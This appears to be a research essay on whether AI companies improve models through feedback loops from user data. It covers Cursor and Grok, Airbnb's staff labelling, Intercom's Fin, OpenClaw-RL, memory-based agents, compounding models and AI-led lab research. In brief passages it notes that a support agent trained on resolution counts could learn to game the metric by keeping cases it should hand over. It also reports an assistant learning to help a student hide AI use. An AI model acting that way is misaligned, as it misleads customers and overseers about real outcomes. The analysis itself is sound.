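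For Grok 4.7, the two companies switched to a larger base model and ran reinforcement learning for longer, with more weight on problems that take many hours. Cursor reports that scores rose from 20.3% to 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 40.4% to 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0. These gains may partly come from letting the model think longer, because the published table compares Grok 4.7 at "extra high" effort with Grok 4.6 at "high". On DeepSWE, the one benchmark where both models ran at high effort, the score rose from 65.2% to 71.0%.

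The companies attribute the improvement in each of these releases to things that money and chips can provide. They may also have added new customer sessions without mentioning it, but if those had been an important reason for the improvement, a company that had just paid $60 billion for Cursor would probably have said so.

### Rivals' work inside the data

Cursor has long let its users choose between models from several companies. When a user chose Claude or GPT, a competitor's model generated the agent's side of the session. Cursor did not disclose in either of its announcements of Grok 4.5 whether the trillions of tokens included such sessions.

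If Grok 4.5 learned from sessions with Claude, some of the apparent value of Cursor's user data would come from Anthropic's model. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can greatly improve a weaker model, as it did in Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiments. A fair test would need another copy of the model, trained only on sessions in which Cursor's own agent did the work.

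Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing systems on Claude's outputs, according to WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026). Cursor changed its terms in June 2025 to add a similar ban on using its service to train competing models (Schneider, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, 2025).

Such terms are hard to apply to a shared session. In the invoice example, the developer wrote the complaint about the export format and the agent wrote the rounding fix, while the committed code mixes the agent's lines with two the developer changed. A company could train its model to predict only the developer's messages, but the competitor's work would still be in the model's context. Whether that breaks a ban on training with outputs depends on the contract's wording, and large customers often have their own contracts.

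xAI's record made its suppliers nervous. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays an account by the news site The Information that xAI did this for months and continued through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut off its official access in January 2026. Musk also said in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, which he called standard practice in the industry.

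On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. It cited Musk's admission and said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. It praised the Cursor team and didn't accuse Cursor itself of training on OpenAI's outputs. None of this shows that Grok 4.5 learned from rivals' work in Cursor's sessions, but the companies best placed to object evidently considered it a serious possibility.

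Anthropic, by contrast, kept supplying Cursor, which preserved an important sales channel for Claude, as the market research firm IDC (2026) observed. OpenAI has since extended its deadline without announcing a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

When Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, SpaceX's terminal-based coding tool adopted Cursor's harness and gained support for models from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX can now use sessions from both products to train a model for the same set of tools, if users have agreed. The sessions will still mix Grok's output with that of competing models, so the company will have to track which model wrote what.

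## Customer support and personal assistants: learning where tests are scarce

Customer support is hard to simulate and grade. A developer can run the repaired invoice code, but no test suite shows whether a support agent has dealt properly with an upset customer. A company therefore has more to gain from people's reactions to support work, but is less certain what those reactions mean.

### Airbnb's staff grade the drafts

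Airbnb had its own support staff supply the judgments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot with 40 of them (the "agent" in the title is a person), who answered American customers by message and had a few hours to reply. For each customer message, one model searches about 10,000 documents and picks 75, a second narrows these down to eight, and a third uses the eight to draft a reply. The staff member sees two drafts and records four judgments. Suppose a guest wants a refund because the host cancelled the night before arrival:

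| Judgment | In the example | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better, and by how much | The second is much better | The model that writes replies |
| Whether to use it, and why | Yes, but it should apologise first | The model that writes replies |
| Which documents were relevant | The page on cancellations by guests was not | Search and ranking |
| What was missing | The rebooking policy | Search |

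Human reviewers and a language model compared these judgments with what the staff member told the customer. For instance, if someone relied on a policy in the reply but marked it irrelevant, the label was probably wrong. Another automatic filter removed 14.3% of the examples for search and ranking and 34.5% of those for writing. Airbnb then retrained all three models on a mixture of old and new judgments. An update now took weeks, compared with three months when staff labelled old conversations in spreadsheets.

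The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. This table compares the original system with versions trained on the spreadsheet labels and on the live ones:

| Measure | Original | Spreadsheet labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the final eight that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
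| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

People preferred the new system's reply in 60% of direct comparisons and the original's in 33%. Staff adopted 4.5% more of the drafts, though Zhao and colleagues don't say whether that is a relative change.

The spreadsheet labels alone account for 60% of the gain in helpfulness and about half of the gain in finding documents. The comparison also favours the live labels, because the test cases came from the same pilot. When the researchers switched off the automatic filter, the live labels produced exactly the same scores as the spreadsheet labels on both search measures and on citations. These three matches could be a copying error, but if they are correct, the filter explains the live labels' whole advantage on those measures.

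A separate experiment with about 2,000 cases supports the suspicion that collecting staff judgments during the conversation matters less than it seems. Immediate judgments were more reliable than later ones only in noting what was missing. Agreement with reviewers on those notes was 76.5% when staff made them immediately and 63.9% when they made them afterwards.

Preferences alone were also a poor guide, since the better of two drafts may still not be good enough to send. Training on clearly preferred drafts raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers trained only on preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137.

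Going by the median times, the four judgments take nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for someone who labels 11 cases. A software company gets comparable verdicts from a test suite in seconds. Airbnb reports that the staff who did this labelling were about as productive as their colleagues, but it warns of fatigue if the labelling goes on for long.

A stronger base model can replace much of this effort. Training raised the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.373 to 0.636, while a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.632 without the training and 0.644 with it. Training on the labels mostly gave the small model abilities the large one already had, which is still useful to a company that wants to run the cheaper model.

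### What counts as resolved

When an agent replies to customers directly, no staff member grades its drafts. Fin, a support agent from the company formerly called Intercom and now owned by Salesforce, relies on the customer instead. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains that the company charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without comment and no human takes over.

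Suppose a customer of the online shop asks about a late refund, and Fin wrongly replies that refunds take a month. If the customer believes this and leaves, the conversation counts as resolved. If Fin instead passes a suspected fraud to a human, as it should, the conversation counts as unresolved. A model trained to maximise resolutions could therefore learn to keep cases it should hand over, or to sound so final that people give up. A passing test can also be wrong, but a developer can inspect and correct it, then run it again on another model's attempt. The same customer's reaction can't be rerun with a different reply.

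In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a business using Fin reported checking its records for 40 conversations. Intercom had marked 16 as resolved by Fin, but the business found that Fin hadn't solved nine of those, which would lower the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. The sample is small and comes from one annoyed customer, but it shows how far Intercom's resolution rate can differ from the customer's own.

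Intercom announced that Fin would learn "from every successful resolution", starting with how it finds and ranks documents. But the labels it then used for search did not depend on whether the customer's problem was resolved. According to *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025), the company took about 2 million real questions and treated a document as a good match if Fin had used it in the answer and a language model had scored it highly.

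After training, every relevant document ranked above every irrelevant one for 74% of English test questions, up from 45%. For businesses that hadn't allowed training on their data, the share rose from 41% to 65%. The resolution rate also rose significantly in two A/B tests, though Intercom doesn't disclose by how much. Using resolutions only to compare two finished versions is probably safer than training on them, because training can directly reward a model for exploiting the measure's faults.

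Such comparisons require a lot of traffic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, says the company cares about changes of a tenth of a percentage point. At Fin's average resolution rate of 67%, which Intercom reported in 2026, detecting such a change with 80% probability would require about 3.5 million conversations with each version. Fin resolved almost 2 million conversations a week at the time, so the test would use all of Fin's traffic for more than two weeks.

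In March 2026, Intercom replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, which had been writing Fin's answers, with its own model, Apex. *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that a large games company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, and calls the set-up a flywheel. This is one customer's result, chosen by the seller, so it is weak evidence of the average improvement. The announcement also doesn't specify whether Apex learned from the difference between resolved and unresolved conversations.

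Its successor, Apex 2.0, produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented claims), according to Fin's product page. But the company had changed both the base model and the training data. The company trains on business customers' conversations by default, after removing identifying details, whereas the coding companies exclude business customers unless those customers opt in. It leaves out customers with a contract covering American health data, those hosted in Europe or Australia, and those that have opted out.

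Before Apex, Fin's resolution rate had risen more than 30 points since launch, and Reid credited only a few of those points to better models. Most of the rest came from improving the search, ranking, prompts and workflow around the model. Some of that work used customers' questions, so deployment data may have contributed to the rise without being used to train the model that wrote the answers.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning from whatever happens next

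A personal assistant has fewer users to learn from and may have to satisfy just one. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the assistant on whatever follows each action, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. The system is built for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The agent's model runs on a server, which collects these responses and updates the model's weights while people continue to use the agent.

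A judge, usually a copy of the same model, extracts up to two signals from each response. The evaluative signal is a rating of the agent's action. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the response contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint about what the agent should have done, which is the directive signal.

In the invoice example, the developer's complaint would produce a −1 and a hint not to change the export function. "Thanks, that works" would produce a +1 and no hint.

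The evaluative reward applies to the whole response. For the directive signal, the system makes a token-by-token comparison much like Kleine Buening and colleagues', but with the hint in the prompt instead of the user's whole reply. It scores each likely token by

P(token) × clip(log P(token | context, hint) − log P(token | context)),

where P(token) is its share of the probability among the model's four likeliest tokens, and "clip" keeps the difference between −1 and 1. If the hint cuts a token's probability from 60% to 3%, the difference is about −3, which becomes −1, so the score is roughly −0.6. Training makes that token less likely. Wang and colleagues generate several hints and keep the one that changes the model's likeliest tokens least, because a hint that demands something very unfamiliar can destabilise training.

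In the main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model simulated three users who gave a 4-billion-parameter agent work based on school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!". None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply met the user's preference in three sessions in a row.

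| Method | Sessions, one agent for all three | Sessions, a separate agent for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped. Hints alone were the weaker signal, presumably because many replies contain no correction that could become a hint. With a separate agent for each person, training was no faster on average than saving notes in memory, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Training was faster only when the three people shared an agent. If the counts are per person, the shared agent had also learned from about three times as many sessions by then.

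A program could detect these preferences about as easily as a failing test, by looking for bold text or counting tokens, and a user could state any of them in one sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the system can pick up simple habits quickly, but not that it can learn harder things, such as when a draft email is tactful enough to send. With the user as the only verifier, the agent also learned to help a student hide the use of AI, and the simulated teacher had no chance to object.

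Wang and colleagues also trained agents on tasks with checkable results. Adding a judge's reward for each step to the reward for the final result raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 on math problems solved with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on operating a computer through its screen. The computer test reused the training tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent could handle new ones.

### Learning on the Job: lessons in a notebook

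An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent a searchable memory, where it wrote one lesson after each conversation in the form "when this happens, do that". All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

The experiment used the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to leave the bank's database in the right state. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents. The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, with a new conversation for each attempt. One version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Another version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

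| Share of attempts that succeeded | No memory | One-bit verdict | Full correction | Reading the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Corrections helped most with tasks the agent couldn't otherwise do. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once after corrections, but only five after verdicts alone. With only verdicts, an agent that never finds the right answer has no success to remember. Its few successes with verdicts alone were more stable, though. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. Perhaps an agent can repeat something it worked out itself more easily than it can follow a rule from outside.

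Since the tasks repeat, the memory partly works as an answer sheet. Even so, Mistral Large solved only 23 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, after receiving the correct actions for every earlier failure. Sonnet 5 solved 48. An agent with the right lesson in memory may still fail to find it, recognise the situation or carry out every step.

The lessons didn't seem to help with other tasks either. By the time the agent reached the last tasks of the first round, its memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet its first-round results were about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule.

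The feedback was perfectly reliable because it came from the benchmark's own checks. Real verdicts would be much less useful to a weak agent. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeds in 64 of 1,000 attempts. If one verdict in ten were wrong, the agent would store about 58 of those successes along with 94 failures, so more than 60% of its stored "successes" would be failures. Judging by the forum user's count, Fin's assumed resolutions might be even less reliable. The experiment shows that an agent can use a correct verdict or correction, but it doesn't show where a bank would get one.

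### Notes or new weights

The two approaches suit different lessons and spread them differently.

| | Memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Every agent that can search the store | Everyone who uses the retrained model |
| How soon | From the next conversation | From minutes or hours to weeks |
| Undoing a lesson | Edit or delete the note | Retrain, or restore an older version |
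| Moving to a new model | Connect it to the same store | Train again on the saved data |

A company can keep its agent's memory private, which suits confidential rules and customers who refuse to let a supplier train on their data. Weight updates also affect people who contributed no data, as Patel found with the businesses that had withheld theirs. They can also impose one group's taste on another. A teacher who wants warm comments and a colleague who wants blunt ones could have separate memories, but a shared model would need some way to tell the two apart.

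Memory changes an agent's behavior quickly only if the agent uses what is stored. Mem0 and Cognee could store a preference after the first complaint, but the small agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment still took about 15 sessions to follow it consistently. Searching memory also takes up time and context in every later conversation, while a retrained model doesn't need to look the preference up.

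If the bank changes a rule, someone can correct the note the same day, whereas restoring an older set of weights would undo every other lesson learned since. But a bad note in a shared store immediately misleads every agent that reads it, and it can be hard to remove completely. Tablan and colleagues' system merges similar notes and derives new ones from groups of them, so a mistake may remain in another note after someone deletes the original.

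Memory's advantage over fine-tuning is clearest when a company replaces the model. With Sonnet 5's notes, Mistral Large did better than it did with its own notes, and better than Sonnet 5 did without memory. Notes from Mistral Large, the weaker model, also helped Sonnet 5. A fine-tuned model's weights don't transfer to a different base model, though the training data may. Airbnb used the same judgments to train models from the Qwen and Llama families, but each model needed its own training run.

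In the invoice example, a note could record that the accountants' software needs the old export format, and the agent could use it the next day. Retraining a model that serves thousands of other businesses on that fact would make little sense. Retraining would be more useful for correcting the agent's tendency to rewrite code nobody mentioned, because that habit could show up in any project, in situations no note describes.

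## How large the gains are and whether they compound

Gains compound only if the improved product brings in data that improve it again, whether the company stores what it learns from users in notes or in new weights. The table covers cases in which the training data came from people's real work or reactions, and excludes experiments with simulated users.

| Case | Signal | Amount of data | Compared with | Gain | Rounds | Gain outside the product's own metrics |
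|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 25 to 33 million requests per checkpoint, share used unknown | Previous model | Acceptance rate +28%, accepted suggestions about +1% | Not published | Not reported |
| Tencent's Echo | Code left in the file | 50,000 examples | Model trained on static data | Acceptance rate 25.7% → 35.7% | Not published | Not reported |
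| Zed's Zeta2 | Half-finished code, with a larger model's answers | About 100,000 starting points | Previous model | Acceptance rate +30% | One | Not reported |
| Copilot's next edit suggestions | Volunteers' recorded edits, later a model's grades | Not published | Previous release | Accepted suggestions +30%, 0% and −4.5% | Three releases | Not reported |
| Alibaba's coding agent | Engineers' replies | 125,528 trajectories | Same conversations without the labels | +6.0 points on average over three SWE-bench tests | One | Yes |
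| Composer 1.5 | Reactions to the agent's work | Billions of tokens per cycle | A/B test | Persisting edits +2.28%, dissatisfied replies −3.13% | Not published | Not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | Cursor's code and sessions | Trillions of tokens | Nothing that isolates the data | Unknown | One | Good scores, cause unclear |
| Airbnb's support drafts | Staff judgments | Over 5,000 cases | Labels from old conversations | Helpfulness 0.691 → 0.713 | One reported | Not reported |
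| Fin's document search | Documents used in answers | About 2 million questions | Search before training | Perfect rankings 45% → 74% | One | Not reported |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' chatbot | Users' replies | 14,000 conversations | Same model before training | 49.3 → 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 | One | Yes |

There is no public case of a live loop with a measured gain on an independent test. Cursor runs the two live loops and has published only product metrics for them. Only Alibaba's agent and the chatbot have gains on public tests that may come from user data, and both learned from a single round of old conversations.

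The gains are hard to compare because most are measured on different scales, but two cases report results on SWE-bench Multilingual. Alibaba's labels and new loss added 7.8 points. Cursor's continued pretraining and simulated tasks, which turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, added 8.6 points. This suggests that user feedback can matter about as much as a big programme of simulated practice. However, Alibaba's model started from about 38% and Kimi from 65%, and points are probably easier to gain from a lower starting score.

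The models that gained most were mostly small or badly suited to the job. Composer 1.5 had already been trained at length in simulation, and training on live use improved it by only 2% or 3%. Echo's acceptance rate rose steadily for five months, but mostly because Tencent kept improving how it prepared the data. The first of Copilot's three releases raised accepted suggestions by 30%, the second left them unchanged, and the third lowered them slightly. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because by then GitHub was partly trying to interrupt people less.

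### A simple model of compounding

Suppose that making a model 1% better brings a further g% improvement, because people use it more and supply more data. Then a 10% improvement from outside the loop, such as a better base model, leads to

10% + 10% × g + 10% × g² + … = 10% / (1 − g).

| g | Final improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

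These values of g are illustrative. With g = 0.2, the loop adds 2 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Each improvement the company makes by other means ends up a quarter larger, which is well worth having, but if the company stops making those improvements, the model soon stops getting better. Any g above zero produces several rounds of progress, so such progress is not evidence of runaway growth.

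If a 1% better model brings 2% more use, 1% more use brings 1% more usable data, and 1% more data makes the model 0.1% better, then g is 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. For g to reach 1 with the last two effects unchanged, a 1% better model would have to bring 10% more use.

Refusals to share data don't necessarily lower g. If half of all existing use is off limits for training, and half of the new use is too, 2% more use still brings 2% more data. Data grows more slowly than use when the growth comes from business customers. If three quarters of the new use is off limits instead of half, 2% more use brings only 1% more data, and g falls to 0.1.

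g also doesn't stay constant. As an example, we can assume that more data could never raise Echo's acceptance rate of 35.7% above 50%, and that the gap to 50% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. At first, 1% more data closes 0.5% of the 14.3-point gap, or 0.07 points, which is a relative improvement of 0.2% in the acceptance rate. Once the rate reaches 45%, which takes about eight times the original data, another 1% more data improves it by less than 0.06%. If a 1% better model always brought 1% more data, g would have dropped from 0.2 to below 0.06.

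The best argument for a larger g is that a better agent also gets different work. In the earlier online shop example, an improved agent received 40 hard tasks instead of 10, while the total number of tasks rose only from 70 to 100. If the agent learns most from hard tasks, counting sessions greatly understates the value of the new data. OpenAI saw something like this among its own researchers, who gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as 2026 went on. It's unclear how much this happens among customers.

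The model also leaves out time. Cursor can retrain Composer in five hours, but a programmer who uses a rival product may not hear for months that Composer has improved, so fast retraining speeds up only part of the loop.

### Which links companies have measured

The effect of data on quality has the most evidence, though the evidence is thin. Tencent varied the number of examples but scored the results by their overlap with reference answers. Alibaba measured what the labels and the method added, but at only one dataset size. To estimate this effect properly, a company would train copies of a model on, say, a quarter, a half and all of its deployment data, then give each copy to randomly chosen users.

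Almost no one has measured how model quality affects use. OpenAI found that people send more messages six months after signing up, but this could be because the models improved or because people formed a habit. A company could learn more by giving a random half of its users a better model for several months and comparing how much work each half delegates. This would show whether existing users respond to quality, but it would miss new customers who come because of the product's reputation.

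More use doesn't always mean more data either. Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, so Cursor collected fewer reactions from the same amount of typing. It would have needed about 27% more use to collect as many as before. At Tencent, the main training set stayed at 50,000 examples for five months, so any extra use of Echo could not have enlarged it. In the model, the link from use to data was therefore zero for those five months.

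The three links also leave out whether a gain survives when the company replaces the model. Cursor was retraining Composer 2 on live use soon after launch, but it built Composer 2.5 from the original Kimi checkpoint, so the new model did not start from the weights that live use had changed. Cursor may have reused the sessions, and its engineers surely kept what they had learned about rewards. But if every new model has to be trained in the same habits again, the gains compound much less than the pace of retraining suggests.

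No company has published data on all of these links for one product, so outsiders can't calculate g for any product. In code completion, g is probably well below 1, since the useful lessons are mostly about when to interrupt and how much to suggest. It is much more uncertain for agents that take on harder work as they improve.

### Whether a lead in data lasts

Dong and colleagues expect companies both to benefit from deployment data and to gain a lasting lead from it. They argue that base models are becoming more alike, so products will be set apart by how well they handle rare, specialised requirements that never appear on the internet. Users of a popular product regularly bring it such requirements. In their account, the company that learns from these fastest attracts more professional users, whose corrections improve the model further. They expect this cycle to become "the primary barrier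 to entry for competitors", and suggest that experience data might one day matter more than pretraining on public text.

Their own results support only part of this. Echo's gains among users outside Tencent suggest it mostly learned general habits, which a competitor could learn from many other sources.

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model when such a lead should last. The firms in their model compete over time and use customers' data to improve their products. Each sale brings in revenue now and improves the product later, so a firm may cut its price to win customers it can learn from. Which firm wins depends on the shape of the learning curve, how far each firm has already moved along it, and which firm customers expect to succeed.

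Suppose one coding company has data from 100 million sessions and a challenger has data from 10 million. If the learning curve flattens after 5 million sessions, the leader's extra data adds nothing. If instead each doubling of the data adds one point of quality, the leader is about 3.3 points ahead. The challenger can then gain a point with 10 million more sessions, while the leader needs 100 million more. To keep its 3.3-point lead, the leader has to keep ten times as much data as the challenger.

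Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everybody, from learning within a user, where a customer's data improve it for that customer. Fin's document search is a clear case of learning across users, since it also improved for businesses that hadn't allowed training on their data. Learning across users makes the product more attractive to new customers but gives existing ones no special reason to stay.

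Learning within a user does create such a reason. An agent that knows the accountants' export format is worth more to the online shop than an equally capable agent that doesn't. But the shop's developer can record the format in a project file that any agent can read. The lock-in is stronger if the old supplier keeps the lessons in a private memory, and stronger still if they exist only in a model trained for that customer.

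In an earlier article for managers, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright also ask how quickly data lose their relevance and how easily rivals can imitate the resulting improvements. A smart thermostat, for example, learns a household's preferences within days, so a rival's thermostat can soon catch up.

Because Tab and Composer learn from on-policy data, last year's rejections give Cursor little advantage over a competitor with plenty of users today. Records of completed work stay useful for longer, but competitors can more easily replace them with public code or a stronger model's answers.

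A competitor can also easily imitate the improved agent by training on its output. Contracts such as Anthropic's forbid this, though xAI reportedly did it. A model's habits, such as when it asks a question or how much code it changes, are visible in its work, so a competitor can copy them without the sessions the model learned them from. Copying is harder when the useful behaviour appears only in a particular company's codebase.

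Researchers have studied a comparable case in web search, where Google has long had far more queries and clicks to learn from than Microsoft's Bing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with American desktop users to find out why so many people use Google. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Among Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it afterwards. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back.

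Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a demand model, which they used to estimate that Bing's share would rise by about 15 percentage points if people had accurate beliefs about quality and faced no obstacles to choosing. They also analyzed Microsoft's search logs and concluded that Google sharing its click and query data with Microsoft might have a limited effect on market share. So a large part of Google's lead seems to come from people's beliefs about quality and their not bothering to switch.

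This is evidence that the company with the most users doesn't necessarily owe its position to their data, but it doesn't show that the data are useless. Bing already handles a great many searches, so more data would probably improve it only a little, whereas a new search engine might gain much more from Google's records. Coding agents may also be at an earlier stage, where additional data helps more. User habits may protect them less, since many programmers can switch models from a menu.

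### Agents that do the research

AI companies now publish more figures about the research and engineering their agents do for the next model than about training on customers' sessions.

OpenAI's November report covers how the company's own researchers use agents. Additional figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic's September paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes public measures of AI-led research, human oversight and the use of computing power. METR, an outside evaluation nonprofit, assessed Anthropic.

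| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours completed without help | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August | $2,400 in October |
| Anthropic | Research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
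| Anthropic, measured by METR | Speed of improvement on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks | No figure | 1.9 times the historical rate |

OpenAI's success rates have the same weakness as acceptance rates, because researchers choose what to delegate. According to EconoTimes, the company warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A shift towards the first kind of task would raise the average even if the agents stayed the same.

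Spending is an even weaker measure of progress. OpenAI attributes the increase in spending partly to more expensive models and changes in the harness. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's charts show agent use growing by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Researchers may be running better experiments, but something other than the supply of agent labour now seems to be limiting them.

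Computing power is a likely bottleneck. In September, OpenAI named it as a constraint that could become more important as others ease, and warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as the individual measures. In a survey of 101 people reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of their computing power, to keep access to frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but respondents seem to have been more reluctant to lose computing power than staff.

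Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of work led by Claude gives a rough idea of how much time agents could save. The company weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and counts a task as led by Claude if Claude does most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach METR's 1.9, the other 74% would also have to go 1.4 times as fast, which is possible because Claude helps with work it doesn't lead.

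The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate is 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's measurement, because scores on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks may improve faster than the systems' performance on open-ended work.

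Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's figures should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. If agents had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a similar effect at OpenAI, which has comparable agents, but its experiment counts don't show one. The argument is somewhat persuasive, though the two companies may use agents differently and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

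In comments the Financial Times reported in November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's latest advances and faster model releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains the term as techniques that let AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. That covers both a model that writes training problems and one that does research. If the easier improvements are running out, AI could also contribute a lot to each new model without making progress faster. An executive's remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a measurement like METR's.

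### Better algorithms and more computing power

Models can also improve without feedback from use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

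The two statements are consistent because researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the final model. A company can use thousands of small experiments to find a more efficient method, then need less computing power to train the model it sells. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

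Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, from a statistical analysis of frontier models, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A company whose methods stood still for a year would then need about six times its rivals' computing power to keep up, unless its user data made up the difference.

However, this kind of estimate can't separate better algorithms from better data. Epoch AI estimates how much of the improvement came from more training compute and attributes the rest to better software. If a company got better results with the same compute by training on excellent customer sessions, that gain would also count as software. Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out a contribution from deployment data either, though he gives no sign that it was large.

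The training curves that companies have started to publish don't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and, as Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning. A loop like Composer's could therefore make an agent much more useful without changing the curve.

### What can pass for a data flywheel

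The labour route, in which agents help build their successors, is the easiest to mistake for a data flywheel, because in both cases people use an agent and a better agent follows. But the labour route doesn't need customers.

The two routes can also overlap. A researcher's session with an agent may produce both a better training method and a trajectory to train on, and the company can use both without a customer's permission. Alibaba and Microsoft already train on their own staff's sessions. If an AI company did the same with its researchers' sessions, even its own staff might struggle to tell how much of the next model's improvement came from the research and how much came from training on the sessions.

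Spending revenue on chips produces the same outward pattern. So do habit and defaults, which can keep users with a product while its models improve for unrelated reasons, much as they help keep people with Google. Algorithmic progress also makes models better every few months, though it isn't a loop in itself. A company whose user numbers rise over the same months can easily credit the improvement to its users.

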